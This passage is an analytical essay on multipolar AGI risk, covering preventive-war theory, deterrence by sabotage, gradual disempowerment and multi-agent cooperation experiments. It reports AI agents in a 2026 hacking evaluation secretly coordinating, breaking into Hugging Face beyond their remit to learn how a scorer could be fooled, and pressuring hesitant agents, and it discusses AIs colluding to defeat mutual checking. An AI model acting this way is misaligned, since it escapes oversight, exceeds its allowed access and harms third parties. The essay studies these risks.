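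*p* also varies between owners. The first owners of AGI will probably be large companies and governments with a lot to lose, while later ones may be more reckless. If 99 owners each have a *p* of 0.01% and one has a *p* of 20%, the total risk is about 21%, and nearly all of it comes from that one owner. In that case, keeping AGI from the worst owner reduces the risk far more than halving the number of owners at random. Because nobody has a good way to estimate *p*, the formula is most useful as a warning about letting AGI spread indefinitely.

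### Why a rapid shift in power makes war more tempting

Both sides lose something in a war, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should prefer a deal that reflects the odds and avoids the losses of fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives reasons why they fight anyway. One is the commitment problem. No higher authority enforces agreements between states, so a deal that both would like may fail because one of them would later break it.

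A growing power can promise a declining one not to exploit its future strength, but once it is strong it has no reason to keep the promise. The declining power may therefore prefer to fight now. Fearon argues that the inability to make a binding promise, and not the growth in power by itself, causes preventive war. A preventive war is fought to stop an unfavourable shift in power, whereas a preemptive war is fought to forestall an attack that seems imminent.

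The speed of the shift matters a lot. Suppose two states share something worth 1 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war would take all of it. Fighting would reduce the declining state's payoff by 0.1 a year. If that state would win today with probability 0.7, war now is worth 10 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 6 to it.

If the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 0.3 next year, its threat to fight will be worth only 9 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 1.8, and the rising state will have no reason to offer more. Even if the rising state hands over everything this year, the declining state gets only 1 + 1.8 = 2.8. It attacks because that is less than it expects to gain by fighting now.

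If the same fall takes ten years, at four percentage points a year, the declining state's threat next year will be worth 9 × (0.66 − 0.1) = 5.04. The rising state can prevent war by handing over 0.96 this year and somewhat less in each later year. Real governments might well refuse to make so large a concession, but it leaves both sides better off than a war would. With these numbers, peace is possible only if power shifts by less than about 4.4 percentage points a year.

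This counts in favour of a slow takeoff, in which a given lead in time produces a smaller lead in capability. But a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test could still shift power far faster than four points a year, and a rival needs some warning to start a preventive war. The most dangerous speed may therefore be an intermediate one, at which governments can see the shift coming and have time to attack, but no deal can make up for what they expect to lose. The leading party may also be tempted to use its advantage first if it expects its rivals to catch up, as some people urged the United States to do with its atomic monopoly.

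Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism underlies preventive wars, preemptive attacks and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. Computing power also seems to affect future bargaining power. A government that gives up chips to settle one dispute will be weaker in the next, so it may refuse an otherwise fair trade.

Outside pressure sometimes solves the commitment problem, because a country that breaks a treaty loses trade and allies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that advanced AI makes the problem particularly severe, since the first country to build superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage. A country with that advantage would not need to worry much about losing its allies.

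Scholars of war doubt that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself. According to Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, this advantage rarely outweighs the losses from fighting, though even a smaller advantage narrows the range of deals that both sides would accept. Suppose two equal states would each lose the equivalent of 10% of what is in dispute by fighting. Both would accept any split that gives one of them between 40% and 60%. If striking first raises either side's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, the range shrinks to between 45% and 55%, and an advantage of more than ten points eliminates it. AGI would make preemptive wars common only if it made surprise attacks more valuable than they have usually been or greatly reduced the attacker's losses.

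### Could defensive AIs keep the peace?

One way to achieve stability is to make attacks fail. Otto Barten and Sammy Martin ask whether AIs that obey their owners could defend the world against an AI capable of taking it over. They favour several overlapping layers of defence, each catching some of what the others miss, but they consider the balance between attack and defence too uncertain to promise success.

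Barten and Martin's most distinctive point is that a hostile AI can ignore the law, while a defensive AI generally has to act within the legal powers of whoever runs it. A private security company can protect its clients' systems but can do little elsewhere. A police force can act only in its own territory and usually only after somebody has broken a law, which would be too late against an AI that gained power legally. An army or a secret service can operate abroad but risks starting a war. In return for obeying the law, defenders can get money and staff legally, with help from the authorities. Governments could give defensive AIs wider powers, but this would make the AIs more dangerous if they were misaligned or if their owners misused them.

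Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more pessimistic, arguing that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs might fail to stop bad ones. Attack is often easier than defence, the well-behaved AGIs may lack the resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them do what defence requires. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve this. That leaves some drastic options, such as using force to prevent anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that do not accept correction from people, or building an enormous defence system after an AGI has already caused a catastrophe. Byrnes thinks the world is unlikely to adopt any of them in time.

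The analysis focuses on misaligned AGIs that attack without restraint before society has prepared. Herd thinks this scenario is less likely, because he expects AGIs to mostly obey their owners and the first owners to avoid apocalyptic attacks. Still, he considers defences against AGI a stopgap that might add months or years of safety, because they would not hold against a superintelligence that could invent novel strategies.

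The case for defence is strongest in cybersecurity. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay by a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, argues that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers. Developers now neglect security because new features earn more money, but they won't have to choose once writing code costs almost nothing. Hospitals and town halls that can't afford security staff could have AIs install updates and watch their networks day and night. In the longer run, AI may make it practical to prove mathematically that widely used software is free of certain kinds of flaws. Attackers may gain at first because they could adopt the new tools faster.

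Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that attackers have the advantage in critical infrastructure, because power and water systems often run on old software that operators can't interrupt to update, or whose makers have gone out of business. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, holds up better. The two accounts are reasonably compatible if the essay describes where security is heading and *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how long the worst-maintained systems will take to get there. The slow repairs in Anthropic's Project Glasswing suggest that could take a while.

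Defeating cyberattacks would not be enough if attackers can turn to biological weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues expect attackers to keep a strong advantage in biology because a disease spreads faster than researchers can develop a cure. The 2026 essay expresses less certainty about who has the advantage, and recommends using the time gained by restricting AI models to build better detection, vaccines and protective equipment.

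The same essay argues more generally for defence, on the grounds that good actors can outthink most attackers if intelligence depends on computing power and they have more of it than bad actors. That seems right when the attackers are terrorists or criminals, but it doesn't settle anything between the United States and China, because each regards itself as the good actor.

### A few cooperating powers

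If defence can't be made reliable, the obvious alternative is to keep the number of controllers small and have them cooperate. Enforcing the worldwide moratorium that Herd hopes for would require watching for new projects everywhere. He thinks good encryption might allow this without ending privacy, but he isn't sure.

One of his readers suggested starting with an alliance and letting it grow. Its members would direct their AIs towards the goals of humanity as a whole, and hope that more people joined than set out on their own. This works better if a lone project can't keep up with a well-funded alliance, so the models of how leads grow and shrink are relevant here.

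Cooperation has to reduce each member's chance of attacking as well as the number of members. If each of five controllers had a 0.1% chance of attacking per year, the chance of an attack over ten years would be 5%, compared with 39% if each had a 1% chance. *Against racing to AGI* proposes to reduce the risk through verification, which lets members confirm that the others are keeping an agreement, and enforcement, which penalizes cheating. The paper notes that rivals cooperated substantially during the Cold War and says that agreed inspections are less likely than threats to lead to war. It also acknowledges that inspections may reveal secrets and that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement strong enough to restrain a state that hopes to dominate the world.

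Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that governments would voluntarily keep an agreement to stop. Armed forces want the very abilities that would trigger the halt, and each side would fear that the other was continuing in secret. Another worry is that the members would abuse their power over everyone else. A club of five governments reduces the risk of an attack partly because nobody outside the club could resist it. The 2026 essay on AI's bad outcomes emphasizes the danger of concentrated power and warns against restricting advanced AI to a privileged few.

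### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a model closer to the nuclear standoff, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals have reason to act because the state might come to dominate everyone, or lose control of its AI and get everyone killed. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM is already the default because large AI projects are conspicuous and hard to protect.

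MAIM gives a declining power facing the commitment problem a way to stop the shift in power without conquering anybody. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to say in advance what they would respond to and how, to keep such action from becoming a wider war. States would also place large data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and allow inspections, so that nobody mistakes an ordinary AI service for a bid for dominance. AIs could carry out some inspections and report only whether a site complies, without revealing its secrets.

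The threat of sabotage deters racing only if it is believable and the damage would be serious. To continue the earlier example, suppose a monopoly is worth 1 and the standoff 0.8. If sabotage leaves the offender with 0.5, racing is worth more on average than the standoff unless the rivals are at least 40% likely to carry out the threat. If sabotage only delays the project by a few months and leaves the offender with 0.75, the threshold rises to 80%.

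In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the threat of sabotage would deter states from building superintelligence, and that sabotage would achieve much. For deterrence to work, everyone would have to be confident that a rival takes superintelligence seriously, would act to stop it, and would either succeed or bring on total war. States have rarely made preventive strikes even when they had good reason to, and North Korea correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons. It also isn't obvious what a few months of delay would achieve, and sabotage by insiders should get harder as AIs do more of the work and check it for errors.

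Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, likewise question whether states would recognise the danger early enough to consider aggressive measures. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, replies that national security agencies will be aware of the stakes. It adds that if a state let AIs design their own successors with little supervision, even its allies would have cause for alarm, since they too would suffer if nobody could control the result. This makes it more likely that somebody would object, though an alarmed government may still be unwilling to attack a nuclear power.

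States also need to know when to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky's earlier proposal for an enforced international halt relies on there being some level of AI progress that outsiders can detect and stop in time. A slow takeoff gives states years to watch for that level, but may offer no obvious place to draw the line. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, a government can always decide that stopping the latest one isn't worth a war.

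Deterrence also conflicts with defensive AI. *Against racing to AGI* points out that AI projects may become very resistant to cyberattack, particularly if they have large numbers of AIs fixing their security flaws. Rivals' only credible threat would then be missiles, which they might fire because of a mistaken belief about what was happening in a data centre. So long-run gains in cybersecurity would make MAIM more dangerous, even though they would make the world safer from criminals. The superpowers faced a similar problem with missile defences, which they limited by treaty in 1972 to keep each other vulnerable. Limiting cyber defence in the same way would be much harder, because the same defences also protect AI models from theft.

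Even a stable standoff would probably be temporary. The same paper predicts that better algorithms and chips will eventually reduce the need for large data centres, leaving saboteurs with smaller targets that are harder to find. It also warns that states in a standoff would train AIs to prevail over hostile people, which is a poor preparation for alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades either, and hope that states will use it to develop inspections and agree on how to proceed. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* combines deterrence with international control from the start. An international organisation would control computing power, and both it and every member state would keep significant capabilities to deter a breach. This would protect members against one of them taking over the organisation, but it would also increase the number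 of parties that could start a fight by mistake.

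## Theory and experiments on cooperation among many AI agents

Alliances, inspections and deterrence all assume that the owners of AGIs decide what their AIs do. Once many AGIs run at the same time, they will increasingly deal directly with one another. One prediction is that owners and their AIs will fail to cooperate, and competition will make each owner hand over more control until nobody controls the outcome. The opposite prediction is that the AIs will cooperate very well with one another and leave people out.

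### Losing control without an attacker

Critch, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), describes how humanity could die out without anybody attacking it. In his scenario, several companies sell software that advises managers, and it soon does most of the managers' work. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade mainly with each other, too fast for banks and regulators to follow. They also sell people excellent goods at low prices, so nobody can show a court that they do harm. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the companies are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies gradually use up the farmland, water and air that people need and machines don't.

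Critch then changes the details of the story, so that engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate too and keep up, while countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. The story ends the same way each time because the pressure to produce more remains. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives even if different people lead and some wander off briefly before rejoining. Aligning or shutting down one AI or one company may therefore change very little, and Critch thinks this is as true of a fast takeoff as of a slow one.

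*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people fairly well, even though companies have always competed, because they needed people. About 60% of American output is paid to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AIs do the work, most people lose their wages and with them their influence as customers, strikers and taxpayers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. The companies can also spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion, which weakens the institutions that might have restrained them.

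Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power, in which people live comfortably on dividends or state payments but direct less and less of the economy, from an absolute one, in which AIs outbid them for land and energy. Neither requires a sudden jump in capability or an AI that plots against anyone, so a slow takeoff does not protect against them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a fair criticism of them as forecasts, though someone would still have to interrupt that progress.

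In the discussion under Critch's post, Christiano asked at what point companies would stop acting on their owners' wishes. He argued that if every company's AI really serves its shareholders, it has no reason to value production for its own sake. It could warn the board about where things were heading, and if breathable air became scarce, it would put as much effort into securing air as it had into building factories. Christiano also thought that looking after people would cost a company very little, so competition wouldn't eliminate the companies that did it.

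Critch agreed that supporting people takes few resources in the long run, but said that consulting them takes many. In his scenario, an AI chief executive meets the board regularly at first. The board finds that the meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to go ahead without them. The AI warns that it will serve the board less well, but the board tells it to carry on. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it.

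Some invented numbers show why the distinction matters. Suppose a fully automated company grows 30% a year. A rival that gives up a hundredth of that growth to look after people grows 29.7% a year, and after twenty years it is less than 5% smaller. If waiting for its board's approval cuts a company's growth to 20%, after twenty years it is a fifth the size of the first. After only two years it would be 15% smaller, which a careful company could survive. So unless takeoff is long or growth is far faster than this, competition won't eliminate the companies that consult people. But their boards might hand over control sooner for fear of falling behind.

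Vanessa Kosoy suggested that if each AI reliably serves its owner, the owners can ask their AIs to work out how to cooperate. An AI that is bad at cooperating has a reason to improve if there is some chance that the others will too. This seems right as long as the owners ask early enough and are willing to accept an agreement that slows everybody down.

### Cooperation that leaves people out

In points 34 and 35 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), Yudkowsky argues that twenty superintelligences with different aims would naturally cooperate with one another but not with humanity. In his view, a superintelligence could study another's code to predict whether it would keep a promise. Humans can't do this, so they couldn't take part in such an agreement.

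This would also defeat plans to have one AI check another's work. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that secretly wants only staples designs tiny machines, and another that secretly wants only paperclips checks the designs. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs, so it doesn't need to know what the checker wants. If the checker can verify the commitment, it gains far more by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it.

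The argument depends heavily on AIs being able to verify each other's promises. A trained model is a huge collection of numbers, and as far as anyone knows, no current AI can read another's well enough to tell whether it will keep a promise. Yudkowsky accepts that AIs of roughly human ability couldn't make such deals. A slow takeoff may include years in which AIs are extremely useful but still can't make binding agreements with each other, although nobody knows when that period would end.

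Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, review a simpler basis for cooperation, which is that the AIs are alike. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and its victim 0. An AI playing against a copy of itself may reason that the copy will probably choose whatever it chooses. If it puts the probability of a match at *s*, then

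- cooperating is worth 3*s*,
- betraying is worth *s* + 5(1 − *s*).

It cooperates if *s* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Decision theorists dispute this argument, because one player's choice does not cause the other's. But an AI that accepts the argument will cooperate easily with its own copies and much less easily with a rival laboratory's AGI.

Two AIs that are not alike have to bargain, and they may fail to agree even if both mean to be fair. Suppose they have to divide 100 units of computing power. One believes in equal shares and asks for 50. The other believes in dividing by contribution and asks for 70, because its owner paid for 70% of the chips. The demands add up to 120, so they can't reach a deal unless one of them gives up its principle.

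Both predictions involve AIs that negotiate superbly with each other, but Critch's automated companies do so only about simple aims, such as producing more. He expects bargaining to fail over complicated aims, such as preserving what people care about. Yudkowsky's AIs turn against people on purpose, while Critch's leave them behind because nobody arranged for a different outcome.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

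Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the AIs' goals and by whether anybody wants the AIs to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure between AIs that have the same goal. To demonstrate it, the researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5 to drive, one by American rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and one by Indian rules, which require pulling over to the left. Another model described each scene to them. Although each driver was competent and both had the same goal, the trained pair blocked the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained versions.

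Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean any outcome between AIs with different goals that leaves some of them worse off than necessary without making the others better off. War is a conflict in this sense, and so is overfishing a shared lake. Collusion is cooperation that someone else has good reason not to want, such as two shops agreeing to keep prices high.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models improve, much as two drivers who can talk will settle on a side of the road. Conflict and collusion come from the agents' goals, and more capable AIs may make both worse, because a model that is better at achieving its goals is also better at fighting or conspiring with others to achieve them.

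### Sellers that keep prices high

Sellers can collude without communicating. *Institutional AI* (2026) studies AI agents in simulated Cournot markets, where sellers choose how much to produce and their total output sets the price. Suppose there are two sellers, production costs nothing, and the price is 120 minus total output. If each maximizes its own profit given the other's output, both produce 40 and earn 1,600. If both cut output to 30, the price rises from 40 to 60 and each earns 1,800.

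A seller that cheats by producing 45 earns 2,025 that round, a gain of 225. If the other seller then returns to 40 for good, the cheater earns 200 less in every later round than if it had not cheated, so two of those rounds more than cancel the gain. Each seller only has to notice and respond to what the other does.

AI sellers may learn to collude on their own because it is profitable. Hammond and colleagues cite several experiments in which pricing programs learned to do so, including one by Calvano and colleagues (2020). They also cite a real case from Germany, where petrol stations began to adopt pricing programs widely in 2017. In markets with two competitors, the stations' margins over wholesale prices rose by 28%. Those programs were much simpler than current AI models, so this kind of cooperation doesn't require general intelligence or an intention to cheat customers.

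Regulators may struggle to stop collusion among AI agents. *Institutional AI* lists difficulties such as deciding which agent is responsible, tracking agents that can change their identity, and distinguishing harmful collusion from useful cooperation.

### Sharing a lake

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, is the best-known test of whether AI agents can share a limited resource. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. Whatever remains in the lake doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish die out. The game lasts at most twelve months. In two other versions with the same arithmetic, the agents are shepherds sharing a pasture or factory owners polluting a river.

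From a full lake, the agents can take 50 tons a month between them for ever. A slightly larger catch is disastrous:

| Monthly catch per agent | Months until the fish run out | Total catch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | still there after 12 | 600 tons |
| 11 tons | 4 | 195 tons |
| 12 tons | 3 | 160 tons |
| 15 tons | 2 | 125 tons |
| 20 tons | 1 | 100 tons |

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models. According to Hammond and colleagues, even the most advanced kept the resource going in only 54% of cases.

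Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing version of the original experiment, with three runs for each model and setting. Large models such as GPT-4-turbo kept the fish stock from collapsing. Small models did so only when told how much the group could catch before the stock began to shrink. Curvo and colleagues also tried mixed groups of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, and a weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, and found that the stronger agents could lead the weaker ones to behave more like them. This is mildly encouraging, because real AGIs will come from different developers.

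The failures probably come more from poor foresight than from selfishness. If four agents catch 10 tons a month and one catches 20, the lake is empty after three months. The greedy agent ends up with about 53 tons, compared with 120 if it had held back all year. It gains from greed only if the other four cut their combined catch to 30 tons a month. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) likewise attributes most of the original failures to an inability to reason about long-term consequences, and an AGI would have no trouble calculating the consequences here.

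*Theory of Scene* (2026) therefore uses a harder version, without the hint or the monthly discussion. The agents have to work out for themselves what would happen if everyone acted as they do.

### When free-riding pays

Better reasoning should help least where an agent really gains by letting others do the work. Safety research may be such a case. Suppose four AGI developers have 20 units of money each, and every unit one spends on safety research gives each of the four a benefit worth 0.4 units, because all can use the results. If they all spend everything on safety research, each ends up with 32. If nobody spends anything, each keeps 20. But if one developer keeps its money while the other three spend theirs, it ends up with 44 and the others with 24.

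Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had AI agents play public-goods games in which players could pay to punish those who contributed nothing. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, models built for step-by-step reasoning avoided paying for punishment and contributed less than other models, which left both the group and the individual agents worse off. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) similarly concludes from several recent studies that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably produce cooperation, and that capable models sometimes fail to coordinate even when doing so wouldn't disadvantage them.

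Newer models behave differently from older ones, but not consistently better. Bigger models are less likely to empty the lake by mistake, but reasoning models are more likely to free-ride when it benefits them. The evidence also lags behind the newest models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) uses the fishing game to test GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, which were all more than a year old by then.

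### Simulated crises

Rivera and colleagues (2024) put AI agents in charge of eight imaginary countries. Hammond and colleagues report that all five models in the study escalated in some way, even from a neutral start with peaceful options available, and that arms races developed quickly. They also cite studies in which models responded more aggressively than people in military simulations and made inconsistent decisions in a crisis.

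These results are a good reason not to let models of that generation make foreign policy decisions. They are weak evidence about AGIs, because the models are now several generations old and nothing real was at stake. A model trained on many accounts of crises that became wars may simply reproduce that pattern. Hammond and colleagues also note that a robust AI might handle a crisis better than people do, since it can take in more information, consider more outcomes and judge its own uncertainty more accurately.

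### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave each other messages. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them, without being told to, took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

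Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks mentioned on the agents' message board were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents could get the answers by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's actual scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

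Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the group as a sprawling hierarchy. The agent that set up the board passed its work to a successor with a bigger budget, which gave out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments that led back to this one. The agents also invented rules for shared property, with owners, holds and vetoes. When the owner of one shared file went silent, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and replaced the file. The owner later returned and thanked it.

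The rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step before going ahead, and some agents overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began to sign their messages cryptographically. Signatures fall far short of the commitments in Yudkowsky's argument, because they show who sent a message but not whether the sender will keep its word.

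Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help other agents. This looks like the opposite of free-riding, though the agents sometimes had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. One recruiter argued to an agent that it had already spoiled its own chance of a valid score, while its information might save hundreds of others.

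More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, although many recognised that it was out of bounds. OpenAI describes one that hesitated for this reason until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent then carried on as if somebody with authority had given permission. Other agents called the attack unethical and left, and a few tried to stop the group from copying private data.

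The incident shows that AIs well short of superintelligence can organise on a large scale against their owner's wishes, without reading each other's code. It is much weaker evidence about AIs with different owners, because about 95% of the agents were copies of one research model and nearly all had the same goal, to pass a test that one company had set. OpenAI thinks the tendency to organise probably carried over from training in which it had taught agents to work together. In its technical report, OpenAI maintains that communication between agents is not a problem in itself.

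Rival owners should perhaps worry more that the agents took on one another's goals. OpenAI admits that its agents aren't careful enough about whom they work with. An AGI with this weakness might help a competitor's AGI just because it asked. That would be neither a bargain nor a betrayal in the sense that either prediction meant.

Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI to study more than a thousand transcripts, many of them very long, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model made mistakes and may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was. The counts of agents and messages are much more reliable than any account of how well the hierarchy worked.

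### From copies of one model to rival AGIs

The laboratory games have small samples, even by the standards of psychology experiments. A group whose true success rate is 40% has about a one in sixteen chance of succeeding in all three runs, and one whose true rate is 55% has a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all five. The gap in the driving experiment, 2 failures compared with 31, is far too big to be luck, but a small difference between two models in the fishing game may be due to chance.

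Most groups in the fishing game also consist of copies of one model. If copies cooperate because they reason alike, the results will overstate how easily rivals would cooperate. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. The Gradient Institute points out that a shared failure is hard to see from outside, because the agents' confident, matching conclusions look like genuine agreement.

Real AGIs would also have owners with secrets, quarrels and unequal power, whereas every agent in the fishing game has the same rights and instructions. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* partly addresses this by giving one agent the right to take everything that is left. Agents in the game still cannot threaten a neighbour, build a second lake or ask for new instructions halfway through. The agents at OpenAI did not stay within the limits of their test when those limits hindered them, and an AGI with much more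 at stake might not either.

A game can still show the effect of changing one condition. The hint helped small models, competent drivers failed when given opposite driving rules, and stronger agents improved the behaviour of weaker ones. These comparisons are more trustworthy than any single survival rate. For AGIs with different owners, the useful experiments would give models from rival laboratories conflicting instructions and unequal resources, then vary whether they could verify each other's promises.

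A twelve-round game cannot test gradual disempowerment, which would take years and work through companies, elections and courts. The closest real case is the flash crash of 2010, a minor one that Hammond and colleagues discuss. Automated traders reacting to one another helped drive American share prices sharply down before they recovered, although no program was attacking anyone. Better evidence would come from the companies now adopting AI agents. If those that drop human approval grow only slightly faster than those that keep it, companies can keep the human boards Critch describes without falling far behind.

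## Evidence from history and from 2025 and 2026 on leads and government responses

Experiments with AI agents can't show what people would do with a real lead over everyone else. The United States had such a lead from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, and AI developers have since had smaller ones.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted a little over four years. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) notes that the war had left Europe in ruins, Britain close to a financial crisis and the Soviet Union facing an enormous task of rebuilding, while the United States was relatively unscathed. With these advantages, the United States was probably better placed than any other country has ever been to stop everybody else from building a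 dangerous technology.

But the arsenal was tiny at first. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In the spring of 1947 none of them was assembled, and a team of 39 needed about two days to put one together. In May 1949 a military committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30–40%. It didn't expect this to make the Soviet government surrender, or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. (The Soviet Union had just won a war in which it lost about 27 million people.)

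So for most of those four years, being the only country with nuclear weapons did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. Its arsenal became large enough to devastate the Soviet Union only in the early 1950s, when the Soviet Union had bombs too. An AI developer could have the same problem if its rivals become able to resist before its AI can stop them.

The United States tried to turn its nuclear lead into a lasting ban on atomic bombs by agreement. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mining onward, and inspect every country. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. That December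 ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

The dispute over who should go first was a commitment problem. A Soviet government that admitted inspectors and gave up its own programme would have had no remedy if the Americans then kept their bombs, and the Americans worried in turn about secret Soviet work. International ownership didn't fully solve this, because the United States could seize any of the authority's plants on American soil in a war. A jointly owned data centre for AGI would have the same weakness.

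Some Americans wanted to use the atomic monopoly before it ended. The military historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of striking an enemy before it could bomb the United States spread widely after the war and influenced military planning, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans were proud of never striking first. In 1950, after the monopoly had ended, TIME's *Background For War* set out the case for a preventive war. The argument was that American superiority would never be greater, even if the United States kept building more bombs than the Soviet Union, because a larger stockpile means little once a rival has enough. The declining power in Fearon's account of preventive war reasons the same way.

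Truman's advisers rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union in April 1950, in a policy paper known as NSC-68. They thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and they doubted that it would force the Soviet Union to surrender. Eisenhower's government reconsidered preventive war and ruled it out in 1954. There was also no obvious deadline during the American nuclear monopoly. A leader that overestimates its lead has less reason to hurry, and eight weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for one.

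The American lead in nuclear weapons resembles a leading AI developer's position fairly closely in some ways. The lead was temporary, Soviet spies helped shorten it, and American experts disagreed about how long it would last. But the leader was a government with an army, and its lead was several times longer than any AI company's. The bomb was also a sharp threshold, since a country either had one or did not. Since the United States did not carry out a pivotal act even with these advantages, a few months' lead in a technology that improves gradually looks even less likely to lead to one.

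Other differences make a pivotal act with AI more likely. Copies of a trained model can start work as soon as there are chips to run them, whereas it took years to make enough plutonium for a large arsenal. An AGI might also find a way to stop rival projects without killing anyone, which would remove much of the moral objection. And the leaders of a laboratory might believe that a rival's AGI would kill everybody, which very few people in 1946 believed about a Soviet bomb. The American nuclear monopoly is also only one case, and Stalin might have used a four-year monopoly differently.

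### How far ahead the leaders are

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. In May 2026 its scores for some of the leading models were:

| Company | Model | Score | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
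| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

The ranges overlap, so even the order of the first four is uncertain. OpenAI's models had gained about 11 points in the previous year, or roughly a point a month, which would put Google and Anthropic about three months behind OpenAI. The companies were even closer on Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two unnamed models. In ratings from March 2026 reported by Stanford HAI (2026), Anthropic was 22 Elo points ahead of OpenAI, so users would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time.

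Which laboratory leads also depends on the test. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41% on a test of turning known flaws in Chrome into working attacks. On a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Mythos Preview scored 66%.

Chinese models have usually been further behind. By Epoch AI's index, they have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a six-month-old American model overall and a four-month-old one on hacking.

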